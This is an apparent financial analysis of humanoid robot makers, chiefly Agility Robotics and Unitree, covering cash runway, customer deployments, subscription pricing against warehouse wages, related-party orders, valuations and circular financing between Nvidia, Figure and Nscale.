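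Agility's operations used $99.8 million in cash in 2025, and the rate was about 73% higher in early 2026. At that higher rate, the $14.7 million it had left on 30 June was enough for about one month. Its management and its auditor, Grant Thornton, warned that without the merger money there was substantial doubt about whether it could stay in business for another year. The $465 million from the merger and related financings removed the immediate danger of running out of cash. It would last about 2.7 years at the early 2026 rate, not counting the costs of the deal and of building robots to rent out.

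Agility spends most of its money on research. At an investor day on 6 October, chief financial officer Michael Beer assumed $115 million for research and development in 2026 and $60 million for sales and administration, according to 钛媒体's *人形机器人的第一份公账，Agility Robotics上市前夜的深度解析* (2026). Agility had probably not published third-quarter results by 23 November, when Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) still used the half-year figures.

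### Where the revenue came from

Agility's revenue in 2025 was almost six times that of 2024, but one order accounted for most of the increase. An unnamed investor in Agility bought five robots for $210,000 each, which brought in $1.04 million, or 58% of the year's revenue. Sankar (2026), in *Agility Robotics*, an analysis for the venture firm Dynamo, found that another $91,500 came from a second investor, which is also a customer and a supplier. Nearly two-thirds of the revenue therefore came from existing investors. In the first half of 2026, Agility sold no robots, and its revenue was 72% lower than a year earlier.

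The revenue from deployments and services is a better guide to the business, since Agility plans to earn most of its money from subscriptions. At the $8,500 a month it plans to charge for Digit 5, the $213,349 it received in 2025 equals the fees for about two robots for a year, and the revenue from early 2026 equals the fees for three or four robots for six months. Agility may charge less for the current model or offer trials at a discount, but either way few customers are paying the planned price.

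Agility's cost of sales in 2025, including labour and installation as well as parts, was about $4.5 million, or 2.5 times revenue. Agility also wrote down its property and equipment by $2.8 million, which left $15.9 million, most of it robots at customers' sites. It did not disclose what it had written down. Sankar suspects that these were older robots that went out of use before the end of the five-year life Agility assumes in its forecasts. If so, a Digit 5 might also become outdated early, and Agility would then lose its last years of subscription fees.

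### Three robots at Flowery Branch

Digit's best-documented job is at a warehouse that GXO runs in Flowery Branch, Georgia. In 2024 Digit handled women's shapewear there for the clothing company Spanx. A wheeled robot brings plastic totes on its shelves, and Digit lifts the totes onto a conveyor. Agility's software, Arc, coordinates the handover. GXO began with a pilot in late 2023 and signed a subscription contract in June 2024, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (2026).

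By November 2025 Digit had moved more than 100,000 totes at GXO. That averages about 196 a day over the 17 months since the contract, or 275 if the site works five days a week. Agility's slides from October 2026 list three robots at GXO. If all three were there from the start, each moved about 90 totes per working day. At an assumed but ordinary pace of 50 totes an hour, one person could move all 275 in five and a half hours.

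The total shows how little work the site has given Digit so far, but it doesn't measure the robots' speed. They may have spent much of the day waiting for totes, and GXO may have started with fewer robots. Neither company has published the hours worked or the totes moved per hour. GXO repeated the 100,000 figure in October 2026, so it is also unclear how much the robots have done since reaching it. Agility says the robots are about 98% accurate while on task. At 275 totes a day, that would mean five or six mistakes, some of which a person probably has to correct.

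GXO is satisfied enough to continue, although it reported that none of its humanoids had entered full production in 2026. The table lists what is known about GXO and the other main customers. The numbers of robots come from Nexithon Technologies, and the dates of the Toyota and Mercado Libre agreements come from ChoZan's *Agility Robotics*.

| Customer | Place | Robots | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
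| GXO | Flowery Branch, Georgia | 3 | At work |
| GXO | Statesville, North Carolina, and Lebanon, Tennessee | not disclosed | Start planned for early 2027 |
| Schaeffler, a German maker of machine parts | plants in the United States | 3 according to Schaeffler, 8 according to Agility | At work |
| Toyota Motor Manufacturing Canada | Canada | 7 under contract | Subscription signed in February 2026; 3 robots being installed in April |
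| Mercado Libre, a Latin American online retailer | San Antonio, Texas | not disclosed | Agreement announced in December 2025 |

Agility may be counting robots that Schaeffler has received but not yet put to work, though neither company has explained the difference. The number of sites is also unclear. Crowe (2026) reported in *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC* that Digit was deployed at nine customer sites, but Nexithon Technologies describes them as "committed" facilities, which may not all have a robot yet. Agility wants up to 25 sites by the end of 2027. Its earlier pilots at Amazon have ended, and it hopes to resume work there with Digit 5.

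Agility also reports more than 65,000 operating hours at customers' sites. The hours per robot depend on how many robots there were. 钛媒体 assumes three to five robots at each of nine sites for one to two years, which gives 720 to 2,400 hours per robot per year, compared with the 2,080 a full-time worker is paid for. If only 15 robots had worked all the hours over two years, each would have averaged about 2,170 hours a year, or roughly one full-time shift.

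Agility's revenue from deployments and services was at most $632,000 between the start of 2024 and June 2026, or less than $10 for each of the 65,000 hours. Some customers own their robots and pay no subscription, which lowers the average. Even so, this revenue gives little support to the claim that many customers already find Digit worth its full price.

### The price of a Digit 5

Agility unveiled Digit 5 on 15 September 2026. It can lift 50 pounds, compared with 35 for the present model, and can change the tools at the ends of its arms. It runs for 90 minutes and then charges for nine minutes, so it could work nearly 22 hours a day. The present model can work at most 16 hours a day, because it needs about two hours of charging after running for about four.

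Agility's S-4 contains illustrative prices for customers who subscribe and for those who buy. A subscription costs $8,500 a month, including software and maintenance, after a $25,000 installation fee. A buyer pays about $200,000 for the robot, $20,000 for installation and $36,000 a year for software and maintenance. Over five years this comes to:

subscription: $25,000 + 60 × $8,500 = $535,000

purchase: $220,000 + 5 × $36,000 = $400,000

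The subscription costs a third more, but the customer can stop when the contract ends. After three years, the subscriber has paid $331,000 and the buyer $328,000, so subscribing is cheaper only for a customer that gives up the robot before then (ignoring resale value). Many customers may well prefer to subscribe because the technology is changing so fast. They also avoid paying $220,000 for a robot that might not do the job.

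For each of the first Digit 5s, Agility expects to spend $150,000 on parts, $15,000 on installation and $15,000 a year on software and maintenance, a total of $240,000 over five years. That would leave $295,000 per subscription, or 55% of the revenue, before the costs of research, sales and administration. The estimate only holds if the robot stays rented out for all five years.

### The robot against a warehouse worker

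US workers who move goods by hand earned a median of $38,220 a year in May 2025, or about $18.38 an hour, according to Bureau of Labor Statistics figures reported by Sankar. He estimates that payroll taxes and benefits, or a staffing agency's markup, raise the warehouse's cost to between $24 and $28 an hour. Agility's comparison uses $30.50 an hour.

A Digit 5 costs $107,000 a year if the installation fee is spread over five years. The table compares this with the cost of one worker per shift, where a shift is 40 paid hours a week. The last two columns give the robot's break-even output as a percentage of what a person would do in the same hours.

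| Shifts per weekday | Workers at $26 an hour | Workers at $30.50 an hour | Output needed at $26 | Output needed at $30.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | $54,080 | $63,440 | 198% | 169% |
| Two | $108,160 | $126,880 | 99% | 84% |
| Three | $162,240 | $190,320 | 66% | 56% |

In a warehouse with one shift, Digit 5 would have to do the work of almost two people. With two shifts it would have to roughly match a person, and with three it could be much slower. Sankar also finds that the costs are equal at about two shifts.

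The robot's output depends on both its speed and its uptime, the part of the shift in which it is actually working:

output = speed × uptime

Charging alone limits uptime to 91% (90 minutes out of every 99), so to break even the robot would have to work at 93% to 109% of a person's speed over two shifts, or 62% to 73% over three. Breakdowns and human help would raise these numbers. If one attendant looks after ten robots, the output needed rises by ten percentage points, because the site pays for a tenth of a person per robot.

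A slow robot would lose the customer money even if it worked around the clock. If Digit 5 worked at half a person's speed with 90% uptime, it would replace labour worth $73,000 a year over three shifts, at $26 an hour. Agility would have to cut the monthly fee to about $5,700 for the customer to break even.

Agility's case looks much better because it assumes long hours. A robot that works 20 hours a day, every day of the year, costs about $14 an hour in subscription fees, less than half the company's figure for a worker. Few warehouses need the same job done for that long, so the robot would probably have to move between tasks. The comparison also leaves out speed. 钛媒体 calculates that at a fifth of a person's speed, the robot would cost 2.3 times as much as a person for the same work, and at a fifteenth, almost seven times as much. Those speeds are guesses, but Agility could replace them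 with a real figure by publishing how many totes a Digit moves in an hour.

Some customers might pay more than the break-even price, for example if they cannot staff the night shift or want to reduce lifting injuries. Wages may also rise during the robot's life while the fee stays the same. Neither helps much at a single-shift site, where the robot costs nearly twice as much as a worker even if it works just as fast.

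### The $300 million order

Agility reports more than $300 million in multi-year orders for Digit 5. All of them come from one customer, which it does not name but identifies as a related party, meaning one with close ties to the company, such as a large shareholder. Dividing $300 million by the five-year subscription price gives about 560 robots. The contract, however, covers 1,000 robots for three years, and the monthly fees alone account for the sum:

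1,000 × 36 × $8,500 = $306 million

The order depends on Digit 5 doing particular jobs at a speed the two sides agree for each one. Each time it meets the agreed speed for a job, another batch of robots is released. This is sensible for a new machine, because the customer does not pay for robots that cannot do the work and Agility does not have to build them. But it also means the order will reach $300 million only if Digit 5 succeeds at every job.

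The customer also receives 453 warrants for each robot that goes into service, or 453,000 in total. Under its accounting policy, Agility subtracts the value of such warrants from revenue. At the merger price, 453,000 new shares would be worth $4.7 million. If the warrants are instead for old Agility shares, each of which became 9.202 new ones, the shares would be worth about $43 million, or 14% of the order. In either case, the customer would gain less if it has to pay to exercise the warrants.

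Agility has postponed Digit 5, the robot that the customer is waiting for. The S-4 originally gave the end of 2026 as its launch date. At the investor day, Agility said that early customers would get the robot in the first half of 2027 and that it would become generally available at the end of that year or in early 2028. The forecast of about 800 working Digit 5 robots in 2027 is therefore hard to believe, since nearly all of them would have to go to early customers and Agility had built about ten by November 2026.

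The order itself may require a fast start. 钛媒体 reports that the service is spread over four years. If each robot is to work for three of those years, Agility has to deliver all 1,000 robots within about a year. The jobs that release each batch could easily delay delivery.

### A factory for 10,000 robots a year

Agility designed its factory in Salem, RoboFab, to build up to 10,000 robots a year. At that rate it could complete the whole order in about five weeks. Agility's prices depend on how many robots it builds. It expects the parts for a Digit 5 to cost $75,000 once it builds 1,000 a year and $30,000 at 10,000 a year. It plans to cut costs by redesigning the joint motors, which make up about a quarter of the cost of parts, using standard components and getting discounts on large purchases. For now, the parts cost more than the roughly $125,000 for the present Digit, because Digit 5 is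 larger and has extra sensors and safety computers.

Agility would need about 3,000 subscriptions to cover its other spending. Each one would contribute $59,000 a year (a fifth of $295,000), and research, sales and administration cost $175 million:

$175 million ÷ $59,000 ≈ 3,000 robots

If the parts cost only $75,000, about 2,400 robots would be enough. Agility would be profitable if it met its forecast of 7,000 robots in 2030, provided that its overheads did not grow much and its prices held. The $300 million order would not be enough to make it profitable. If the customer returned the robots after three years, each would have brought in $331,000 and cost Agility $210,000. The total contribution of $121 million, before subtracting the warrants, would cover about eight months of overheads. Agility could then rent out the used robots again if there were still demand for them.

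Like Apptronik, Agility would have to pay for its rented robots up front. The parts for 1,000 robots would cost $150 million at the launch price, almost a third of what the merger and related financings brought in. Agility has never financed robots with debt, but it wants to borrow at less than 10% interest, and Beer gave access to lenders as one reason for going public. Sankar assumes that a lender would cover 80% of the parts cost at 12% interest. Repaying the loan over three years would take $3,986 a month per robot, leaving Agility about $3,264 a month per robot after maintenance, enough to keep the business viable during the contract.

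A lender would worry more about what happens afterwards. Agility books the subscriptions as service contracts, so the customer's payments depend on Agility continuing to provide a working robot, and no other company could take over Digit's maintenance. Spreading the loan over five years would reduce the monthly payments, but the loan would run two years past the end of a three-year contract. A customer with a single shift would owe $8,500 a month until the contract ended but would have little reason to renew.

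## Unitree: a Chinese maker that sells robots in volume

Unitree Robotics, based in Hangzhou, sold 5,215 humanoids in 2025 and made a profit. Its shares have traded in Shanghai since August 2026, so its accounts are public, as Agility's are. Wang Xingxing founded the company in 2016 and started with four-legged robots, which share some components with the humanoids.

### Sales and profit

The table uses figures from the company's prospectus, 宇树科技's *首次公开发行股票并在科创板上市招股说明书* (2026) (宇树科技 is Unitree's Chinese name). Adjusted profit leaves out one-off items.

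| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids sold | 5 | 412 | 5,215 |
| Average price per humanoid (yuan) | 593,400 | 260,400 | 166,400 |
| Robot dogs sold | 3,121 | 7,136 | 23,037 |
| Revenue (million yuan) | 159 | 393 | 1,699 |
| Adjusted net profit (million yuan) | −18 | 78 | 591 |

Unitree's revenue in 2025 was $255 million (at the late-October 2026 exchange rate of about 6.66 yuan to the dollar), and slightly more than half of it came from humanoids. The company shipped 5,511 humanoids that year but did not count some of them as sold, because customers had not yet formally accepted them. Net profit before adjustment was only 278 million yuan, mainly because of a 349 million yuan charge for shares issued to a staff ownership plan. Like much of Agility's loss, this was a non-cash charge.

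Unitree's humanoids sold for about $25,000 on average. Dividing its humanoid costs by the number sold gives about $9,200 each, including labour and factory costs, whereas Agility expects to spend $150,000 on parts alone for each of its first Digit 5s. The machines are not equivalent, because Unitree's main model, the G1, is a medium-sized robot that customers don't buy to lift 50-pound totes. But Unitree also lowers its costs by designing and assembling its own motors, gears and joints, and it spreads the expense over thousands of robots.

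Unitree's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 rose 56% to 1.82 billion yuan, while adjusted profit fell 19% to 349 million yuan, according to 高's *宇树科技发布第三季度报告* (2026). Research spending in the third quarter was 250% higher than a year earlier, and Z Finance's *宇树上市首份季报* (2026) puts it at 19% of revenue. Unitree says the extra money is going mainly into AI models, computing, researchers and new products. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, was 50.6% in the third quarter, compared with 60.4% in 2025.

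### The Shanghai listing

*Unitree STAR Market debut may reshape humanoid robot valuations* (Zhang, 2026) reported that Unitree planned to raise 4.2 billion yuan ($623 million) and spend up to 85% of it on research and development. It offered 40.45 million new shares, equal to 10% of the company after the offering. It needed about 104 yuan per share to reach its target, but set the price at 150.80 yuan after collecting bids from institutions, and so raised 6.1 billion yuan (about $900 million). That is close to the amount Figure's investors committed for about 2.6% of Figure.

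The issue price valued Unitree at about 61 billion yuan, or $9 billion, according to Yicai Global's *Unitree Robotics Opens Subscriptions for Shanghai IPO*. Its last private round, in June 2025, had valued it at 12.7 billion yuan post-money. The shares opened at 1,100 yuan on 19 August, more than seven times the issue price. That valued the company at 444.9 billion yuan, or about $66 billion, according to Global Times' *Unitree Robotics opens 629.44% higher per share on Shanghai Stock Exchange* (2026).

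The share price then fell to 404 yuan on 15 October and doubled to 809 yuan by 10 November (东方财富网, 2026, *404.03元→809元！宇树科技18个交易日股价翻倍 市值重回3000亿元*). On 23 November the shares traded at 651.89 yuan, which valued Unitree at 263.7 billion yuan (卢, 2026, *持续拉升，宇树科技涨超10%，市值超2600亿元*). That is about $39.6 billion, almost the same as Figure's valuation.

As with Agility, the price of a small fraction of the shares sets the valuation of the whole company. Chinese law bars pre-listing shareholders from selling for the first year after a listing, so at most the newly issued 10% of shares can trade until August 2027.

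### Who buys the robots

Unitree's humanoids go mainly to commercial shows and to research, and are not yet used on a large scale in production work, according to 财新网's *宇树发布上市后首份财报 营收增速放缓、利润下降* (2026). The company names universities, research institutes and technology companies as typical customers. Teachers and software developers also use the robots. No single customer accounted for more than about 3% of revenue in 2025, so Unitree depends much less on individual buyers than Agility does. Customers outside mainland China provided about 44% of revenue from its main business.

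Entertainment is both a market for Unitree's robots and a way to advertise them. Sixteen Unitree humanoids danced in the Spring Festival Gala, China's most-watched television show, in early 2025, and 25 performed martial arts there a year later. Unitree says the first appearance helped its domestic sales. Some companies buy robots to rent out for events, and Unitree warns that cooling demand for rentals could lead to price cuts across the industry.

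These sales show that Unitree can build humanoids cheaply and that people want them, but they provide little evidence about whether a humanoid can replace a worker. A laboratory buys a robot to study it. If the robot falls over or drops a box, the researchers may learn something, and a student can stand it back up. The laboratory compares the robot's price with that of other laboratory equipment, whereas a warehouse compares it with wages and needs the robot to work through every shift. A show robot performs a rehearsed routine for a few minutes, with staff nearby.

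The research market also has a limit. If 10,000 laboratories worldwide each wanted two humanoids and replaced them every four years, they would buy 5,000 a year, about as many as Unitree sold in 2025. Growth far beyond that would have to come from households, entertainment or paid work.

Unitree acknowledges in its prospectus that it had not yet put its own general AI model for robots into its products on a large scale and was still testing it in places such as its own factory. It also lists battery life, durability and hand precision among the unsolved problems. Its industrial customers, in fields such as inspection and firefighting, have so far mainly bought its robot dogs.

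Research sales could still help Unitree reach the labour market, because its customers develop software for its robots. Apple researchers tested a control system called HALO on a G1 in six real places that they had not mapped. 胡 (2026) reports in *宇树科技盘中市值重回3000亿元* that it succeeded in an average of 91% of 360 single-task trials. Unitree did not have to pay for that work. Unitree also plans a joint venture with a unit of China National Petroleum to sell robots for industrial jobs.

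### Five valuations side by side

The table compares Unitree with the other four makers. Unitree's and Agility's valuations are based on their share prices in November 2026, and Agility's includes shares promised to staff. The other valuations are from each company's last announced funding round.

| Company | Valuation | Latest yearly revenue | Robots delivered | Valuation ÷ revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
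| Unitree | $39.6 billion | $255 million (2025) | 5,511 humanoids shipped in 2025 | 155 |
| Figure | $39 billion | unknown | unknown; about 1,000 of the current model built, most apparently kept by Figure | unknown |
| NEURA | about $7 billion | unknown for 2025; perhaps €50 million in 2024 | humanoids unknown | unknown; about 120 on the 2024 estimate |
| Apptronik | about $5.5 billion | unknown | unknown; "hundreds" of Apollo 2 built | unknown |
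| Agility | $2.1 billion | $1.8 million (2025) | total unknown; 9 to 18 at GXO, Schaeffler and Toyota | about 1,200 |

Agility's multiple is so high because its revenue is close to zero, and a single large order would change it completely. A more useful comparison is the revenue each company would need to match Unitree's multiple. Figure would need $251 million a year, or about 2,800 robots working for customers all year at the $90,000 per robot in the memo to its investors. Apptronik would need about 390 robots at the same price, and Agility about 130 at its planned subscription fee.

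But Unitree's present multiple is a generous standard, since the institutions that bid before the listing accepted a lower one, 36 times revenue. To match that multiple, Figure would need about 12,000 rented robots, Apptronik 1,700 and Agility 570. The lower multiple may be too strict, since ChinaTechNews' *Unitree IPO Oversubscribed 5,550 Times* (2026) shows investors wanted far more shares than Unitree was selling at that price. Still, none of the three companies has shown that customers are paying for anything close to even the smaller number of robots it would need at Unitree's present multiple.

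### Do the Western companies deserve more?

The case for a higher multiple depends on what a robot can earn. Unitree receives about $25,000 for selling an average humanoid, while a robot rented out at $90,000 a year brings in $450,000 over five years, or 18 times as much. If Figure's robots can do work that earns such rent without supervision, Figure's present revenue and the number of robots Unitree has shipped are both poor guides to Figure's value.

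The Western companies would also need better AI than Unitree for long enough to profit from it. They are spending more. Figure's data collection alone costs about $420 million a year, whereas Unitree spent 263 million yuan ($39 million) on all its research in the first nine months of 2026. Unitree acknowledges that it focused for a long time on bodies and movement, and that it had not collected real-world data on a large scale by the end of 2025. It intends to close the gap by putting 2.02 billion yuan ($304 million) of its listing proceeds into AI models.

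Trade barriers could help the American companies too. If the United States kept Chinese humanoids out of its warehouses and factories, local makers could charge more there. The barriers would do less for their sales in countries that admit both Chinese and American robots. Unitree lists tariffs and export controls among its main risks, and it imports about a fifth of its materials.

Low Chinese robot prices could limit what Figure can charge. If several companies develop models good enough for warehouse work and one of those models runs on a $25,000 Chinese robot, the robot's owner could rent it out for $2,000 a month and recover the purchase price in about a year. Figure could then hardly charge $7,500 a month for the same job. The price gap would be smaller for heavy loads, because a robot strong enough to carry them would cost more than Unitree's G1. But Unitree's average price fell 36%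 in 2025, partly because customers moved to smaller models.

Unitree also has less to prove, because it has already shown that it can manufacture thousands of humanoids, find buyers and earn a profit. It could enter the labour market later if the software becomes good enough. The Western companies have to solve the technical problem and build a profitable business before their money runs out. A higher multiple than Unitree's is reasonable only for an investor who thinks they are well ahead on the technical problem. Their published results do not establish that, and their valuations do not look cheap against Unitree's wildly fluctuating share price.

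### Beijing's warning about similar robots

In November 2025 China's state planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, warned that the country had more than 150 humanoid companies and that a flood of very similar products could crowd out research. Sales vary widely between companies, according to figures in Unitree's prospectus. UBTech sold 1,079 full-size humanoids in 2025, Leju sold 910 humanoids of all sizes over three years, and Deep Robotics, which mainly makes robot dogs, sold four.

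Unitree cut its prices in 2025, partly because of new competitors, and reported no significant further change in the first months of 2026. The authorities have kept the stock market open to the industry since the warning. The Shanghai exchange approved Unitree's application within 73 days, according to China Daily's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector* (2026), and Zhang describes a wider wave of Chinese robotics companies seeking to raise money from public investors. Keeping the market open is compatible with the warning if most of the money goes to the leading companies. It could also keep weaker companies alive, because analysts expected Unitree's share price to become a reference for valuing its rivals.

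### How many humanoids the world buys

ChinaTechNews gives Unitree 37% of world humanoid shipments in 2025, which implies a total of about 15,000 robots. The research firm Omdia had earlier estimated 13,000 and ranked the Shanghai company AgiBot ahead of Unitree. The ranking can easily change with the definition of a humanoid. Unitree's own count, for example, excludes two-armed robots on wheels. NEURA's target of millions of robots by 2030 is far larger than either total.

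The research firm TrendForce forecast more than 50,000 humanoid shipments in 2026. Unitree's revenue allows a rough check before full-year figures are available. To keep a 37% share of 50,000, Unitree would have to ship 18,500 humanoids in the year, or nearly 13,900 in nine months. At that volume, if humanoids brought in 60% of its nine-month revenue, their average price must have fallen to about 79,000 yuan, less than half the 2025 level. That is possible if its small, cheap R1 sold very well. Otherwise, Unitree has lost market share or the forecast was too high.

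Three other makers could change these numbers. Tesla has announced small-scale trial production of its third-generation Optimus humanoid, and Unitree expects Tesla to become a direct competitor once it manufactures in volume. Boston Dynamics, which Hyundai controls, presented a production version of its Atlas humanoid in January 2026 and had already assigned that year's robots to Hyundai and Google DeepMind. The British company Humanoid raised $152 million in July 2026 at a valuation of $1.35 billion, about a quarter of Apptronik's.

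## Investors that are also suppliers and customers

Figure, NEURA, Apptronik and Agility have sold few humanoids, so the main evidence for their valuations is that investors agreed to buy shares at those prices. But several of those investors also sell to the companies they fund or want to use the companies' robots.

| Investor | Has invested in | What it supplies | What it buys or tests |
|---|---|---|---|
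| Nvidia | NEURA, Figure, Agility | Chips and software | No robots, as far as is known |
| Amazon | NEURA, Agility | A cooperation with NEURA, announced in April 2026 | Tested Agility's Digit from 2023; those pilots have ended |
| Google | Apptronik | The Gemini Robotics AI models | Collects training data with Apollo robots |
| Mercedes-Benz | Apptronik | Nothing known | Pilots Apollo in its factories |
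| Bosch | NEURA | Joint software development and data from its factories | No firm order known |
| Schaeffler | NEURA, Agility | Joint actuators for NEURA; possibly parts for Agility | Uses Digit in American plants; plans to use thousands of humanoids |
| Foxconn | Agility | Could build robots, as it builds electronics for other companies | Could use robots in its own factories |
| Nscale | Figure | Computing time on Nvidia chips | May try humanoids in its supply chain |

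Foxconn led Agility's PIPE, but its tie is the least clear. Nvidia's closest tie is to Figure. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in Figure's announcement of the Nscale deal that Figure trains its models on Nvidia chips, tests them in Nvidia's simulator and runs them on Nvidia chips inside the robots. Agility was the first partner to build Nvidia's safety system, Halos, into a humanoid, according to *Nvidia Leads $190M into Upscale AI at $2B Valuation*. Nvidia can therefore profit if any one of the three companies succeeds, and can profit even from one that fails after buying a lot of its chips.

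### Schaeffler's several roles

Schaeffler makes bearings and other machine parts, mostly for the car industry. In November 2024 it bought a minority stake in Agility and agreed to buy Digit robots for its plants. A year later it announced a partnership with NEURA to develop and supply actuators, the motor-and-gear units that move a robot's joints. It also planned to use several thousand humanoids in its own factories by 2035. It then invested in NEURA's Series C, which made it NEURA's shareholder, supplier and likely customer.

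Schaeffler's role as a parts supplier to Agility is less certain. Schaeffler fits the description of an unnamed investor in Sankar's analysis that is both a customer and a supplier of Agility and paid Agility $91,500 in 2025. If Schaeffler is that investor, it paid less than the planned annual fee for one Digit 5 ($102,000), although it says it has three robots at work. Schaeffler may have received the robots late in the year or paid a lower price for a trial.

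Selling parts to Agility could matter about as much to Schaeffler as the value of its Agility shares. If Schaeffler supplied the joint motors for the 7,000 robots in Agility's 2030 forecast, at a quarter of the expected parts cost of $75,000 per robot, it would receive about $131 million. At an assumed profit margin of 10%, it would earn $13 million. A hypothetical 1% stake in Agility was worth about $21 million at the November share price, so the profit on parts would more than cover the loss if the stake fell by half.

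Schaeffler has invested in both NEURA and Agility rather than choosing between them. This is sensible for a company that wants to sell joints to whichever maker grows, and manufacturers often want a second supplier for their own factories. But it makes its investments better evidence that someone will build humanoids in large numbers than that NEURA is worth $7 billion or Agility $2.5 billion.

### Figure's contract with Nscale

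Nscale is a London company that builds data centres and rents out computing on Nvidia chips. On 3 September 2026, Nscale and Figure announced a deal for $3.5 billion of computing, which they intend to expand to more than $6 billion. The initial deal is larger than the roughly $1.9 billion Figure had raised in its history. Nscale also bought shares in Figure and became its "preferred compute provider", according to TelecomTV's *Nscale and Figure sign strategic partnership*.

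Reports differ on who made the commitment. Reuters' *AI cloud firm Nscale commits compute worth $3.5 billion* (2026) describes Nscale as committing computing resources to Figure, while Koetsier describes Figure as committing the money. Dina's *Nscale Figure deal* (2026) calls it an agreement to sell at least $3.5 billion of computing, which would normally bind both companies. But neither has published the minimum payments or cancellation terms, so Figure may be able to leave the contract after paying much less than $3.5 billion.

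The length of the contract is also unknown beyond Reuters' description of it as "multi-year". Nscale's contracts run for 5.7 years on average, according to The Energy Mag's *Nvidia-Backed Nscale Touts $103 Billion Contract Book Ahead of IPO*. If Figure's does too, and the payments are even:

$3.5 billion ÷ 5.7 years ≈ $614 million a year

In return, Figure can use the chips but does not own them. The companies mention up to 100,000 Nvidia Vera Rubin GPUs (the processors that train AI models), starting in the second half of 2027 in Barstow, Texas. The $3.5 billion probably does not pay for that many. Spread over 100,000 GPUs running for 5.7 years, it comes to $0.70 per GPU-hour, whereas providers typically charge a few dollars for new AI chips. At an assumed $3 an hour, Figure would get about 23,000 GPUs for the whole period.

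Neither company has said when payments are due. Customers of such providers usually pay as they use the capacity, sometimes after a deposit, so Figure may owe little before late 2027. This would explain how it could sign a contract for almost twice what it had raised.

Figure could pay the first bills from the more than $2 billion in cash it reported in October. But computing and data collection together would cost more than $1 billion a year, before Figure paid any staff or built any robots. To cover the computing alone from customers' fees, Figure would have to rent out about 6,800 robots at $90,000 a year each. It will almost certainly have to sell more shares. The $1 billion investment that Nvidia was reportedly discussing would pay for about 20 months of computing. Nscale's investment may also help, although Nscale could have paid partly in computing time instead of cash.

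Nscale may also fail to deliver on time. It lost $1.02 billion on revenue of $140.6 million in the first half of 2026 (Rijo, *Nscale loses $1.02bn in six months*, 2026), and by the end of September it owed $5.52 billion (EconoTimes, *Nscale Estimates Revenue at 14 Times Year-Earlier Level in IPO Filing*, 2026). It still has to raise at least $30 billion to build data centres for a much larger customer, the AI company Anthropic, and has reportedly postponed its stock market listing to 2027 (东方财富网, *Nscale被曝推迟IPO至明年 446亿美元Anthropic合同交付面临融资考验*, 2026).

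Power at Barstow could be another constraint. Nscale already plans a 234-megawatt development there, where it will install 104,000 GPUs for Microsoft from the third quarter of 2027, according to Computer Weekly's *AI factory builder Nscale announces another $2bn of funding*. At the same power per GPU, 100,000 more for Figure would need another 225 megawatts.

Koetsier suspects that the contract served mainly to make Nscale look better to investors before its listing, by adding to its contracted revenue. The timing partly supports this, since Nscale publicly filed its prospectus 15 days later. But the prospectus counts its $103.4 billion of customer commitments up to 31 August, and Reuters reports that Nscale signed with Figure on 3 September, so the total seems to leave Figure out. Including the $3.5 billion contract would have added only about 3%. Figure may have been more useful to Nscale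 as a new kind of customer, because Microsoft and Anthropic account for about 85% of the total.

### One dollar from Nvidia and back

In circular financing, a supplier invests in a customer, which then uses the money to buy the supplier's products. Here, the money could go from Nvidia to Figure, from Figure to Nscale for computing, and from Nscale back to Nvidia for chips. Nvidia also funds Nscale directly, which creates a shorter loop.

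| Payment | What is documented | What is not |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia to Figure | Investments in 2024 and 2025 | The amounts, and whether Nvidia went ahead with the further $1 billion |
| Figure to Nscale | The $3.5 billion deal | Any payment so far, and the schedule |
| Nscale to Nvidia | Nscale's data centres use Nvidia GPUs, and Figure's capacity is to run on them | An order for Figure's chips, and its price |
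| Nvidia to Nscale | Investments in 2025 and March 2026, and a $1 billion commitment in September 2026 | Whether Nvidia has paid the $1 billion |
| Nscale to Figure | Purchase of a stake | The amount, and whether Nscale paid in cash |

Bloomberg's *UK’s Nscale Raises $1.1 Billion in AI Data Center Frenzy* (2025) names Nvidia as an investor in Nscale's 2025 round, and Reuters' *Nvidia-Backed Data-Center Firm Nscale Valued at $14.6 Billion in Latest Funding Round* (2026) names it again in March. Nvidia's $1 billion was part of a $3.36 billion sale of convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares when Nscale lists. Stanciuc's *Nscale closed a $3.36B pre-IPO round led by Third Point* (2026) reports that Nvidia's payment was due in mid-November and that its notes convert into non-voting shares.

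Nvidia's $1 billion in financing for Nscale cannot be traced to Figure's chips in particular, because Nscale has far larger customers to build for. Koetsier wrote in early September that Nvidia's financing matched Figure's commitment to Nscale, which would suggest that Nvidia was covering Figure's bill, but the terms Nscale later agreed do not fit this. The whole note sale came close to $3.5 billion, but other investors provided most of it.

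Nvidia can break even on Figure at a higher valuation if some of its investment returns as profit on hardware sales. Suppose, using invented proportions, that Nvidia invests one dollar in Figure, Figure spends 50 cents of it at Nscale, and Nscale spends 30 cents of that on Nvidia hardware. If three-quarters of the hardware price is gross profit, Nvidia earns 22.5 cents and has paid a net 77.5 cents for a dollar's worth of shares at the price of the round. At a $39 billion valuation, Nvidia could then break even if Figure were worth only about $30 billion, while an investor with nothing to sell would lose almost a quarter of its money.

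This discount exists only if the investment causes the sale. If Figure would have bought the same computing with other investors' money, Nvidia would have earned the 22.5 cents anyway and should judge the shares without counting that money. The investment may have little effect on what Figure buys, since many AI developers choose Nvidia chips without any investment from Nvidia.

Dina cites a Bloomberg reporter's observation that some people on Wall Street think such deals can make demand look larger than it is. In the example, one dollar of investment produces 50 cents of revenue for Nscale and 30 cents for Nvidia, although no factory or household has paid for a robot. The revenue is still real, because Nscale provides computing that Figure uses to train models. Suppliers have long financed their customers, for instance by lending airlines the money to buy aircraft. The arrangement works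 if passengers, or in Figure's case companies that rent robots, eventually pay enough to cover the cost. If they don't, the supplier loses both its investment and a customer whose orders it helped fund.

Nvidia can afford to lose an investment in Figure more easily than most investors can. It holds about $99 billion of shares in companies that buy its chips, according to Stanciuc, so another $1 billion for Figure would add about 1%. A small venture fund that put a third of its money into Figure would have much more reason to negotiate the price.

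### How much weight the price deserves

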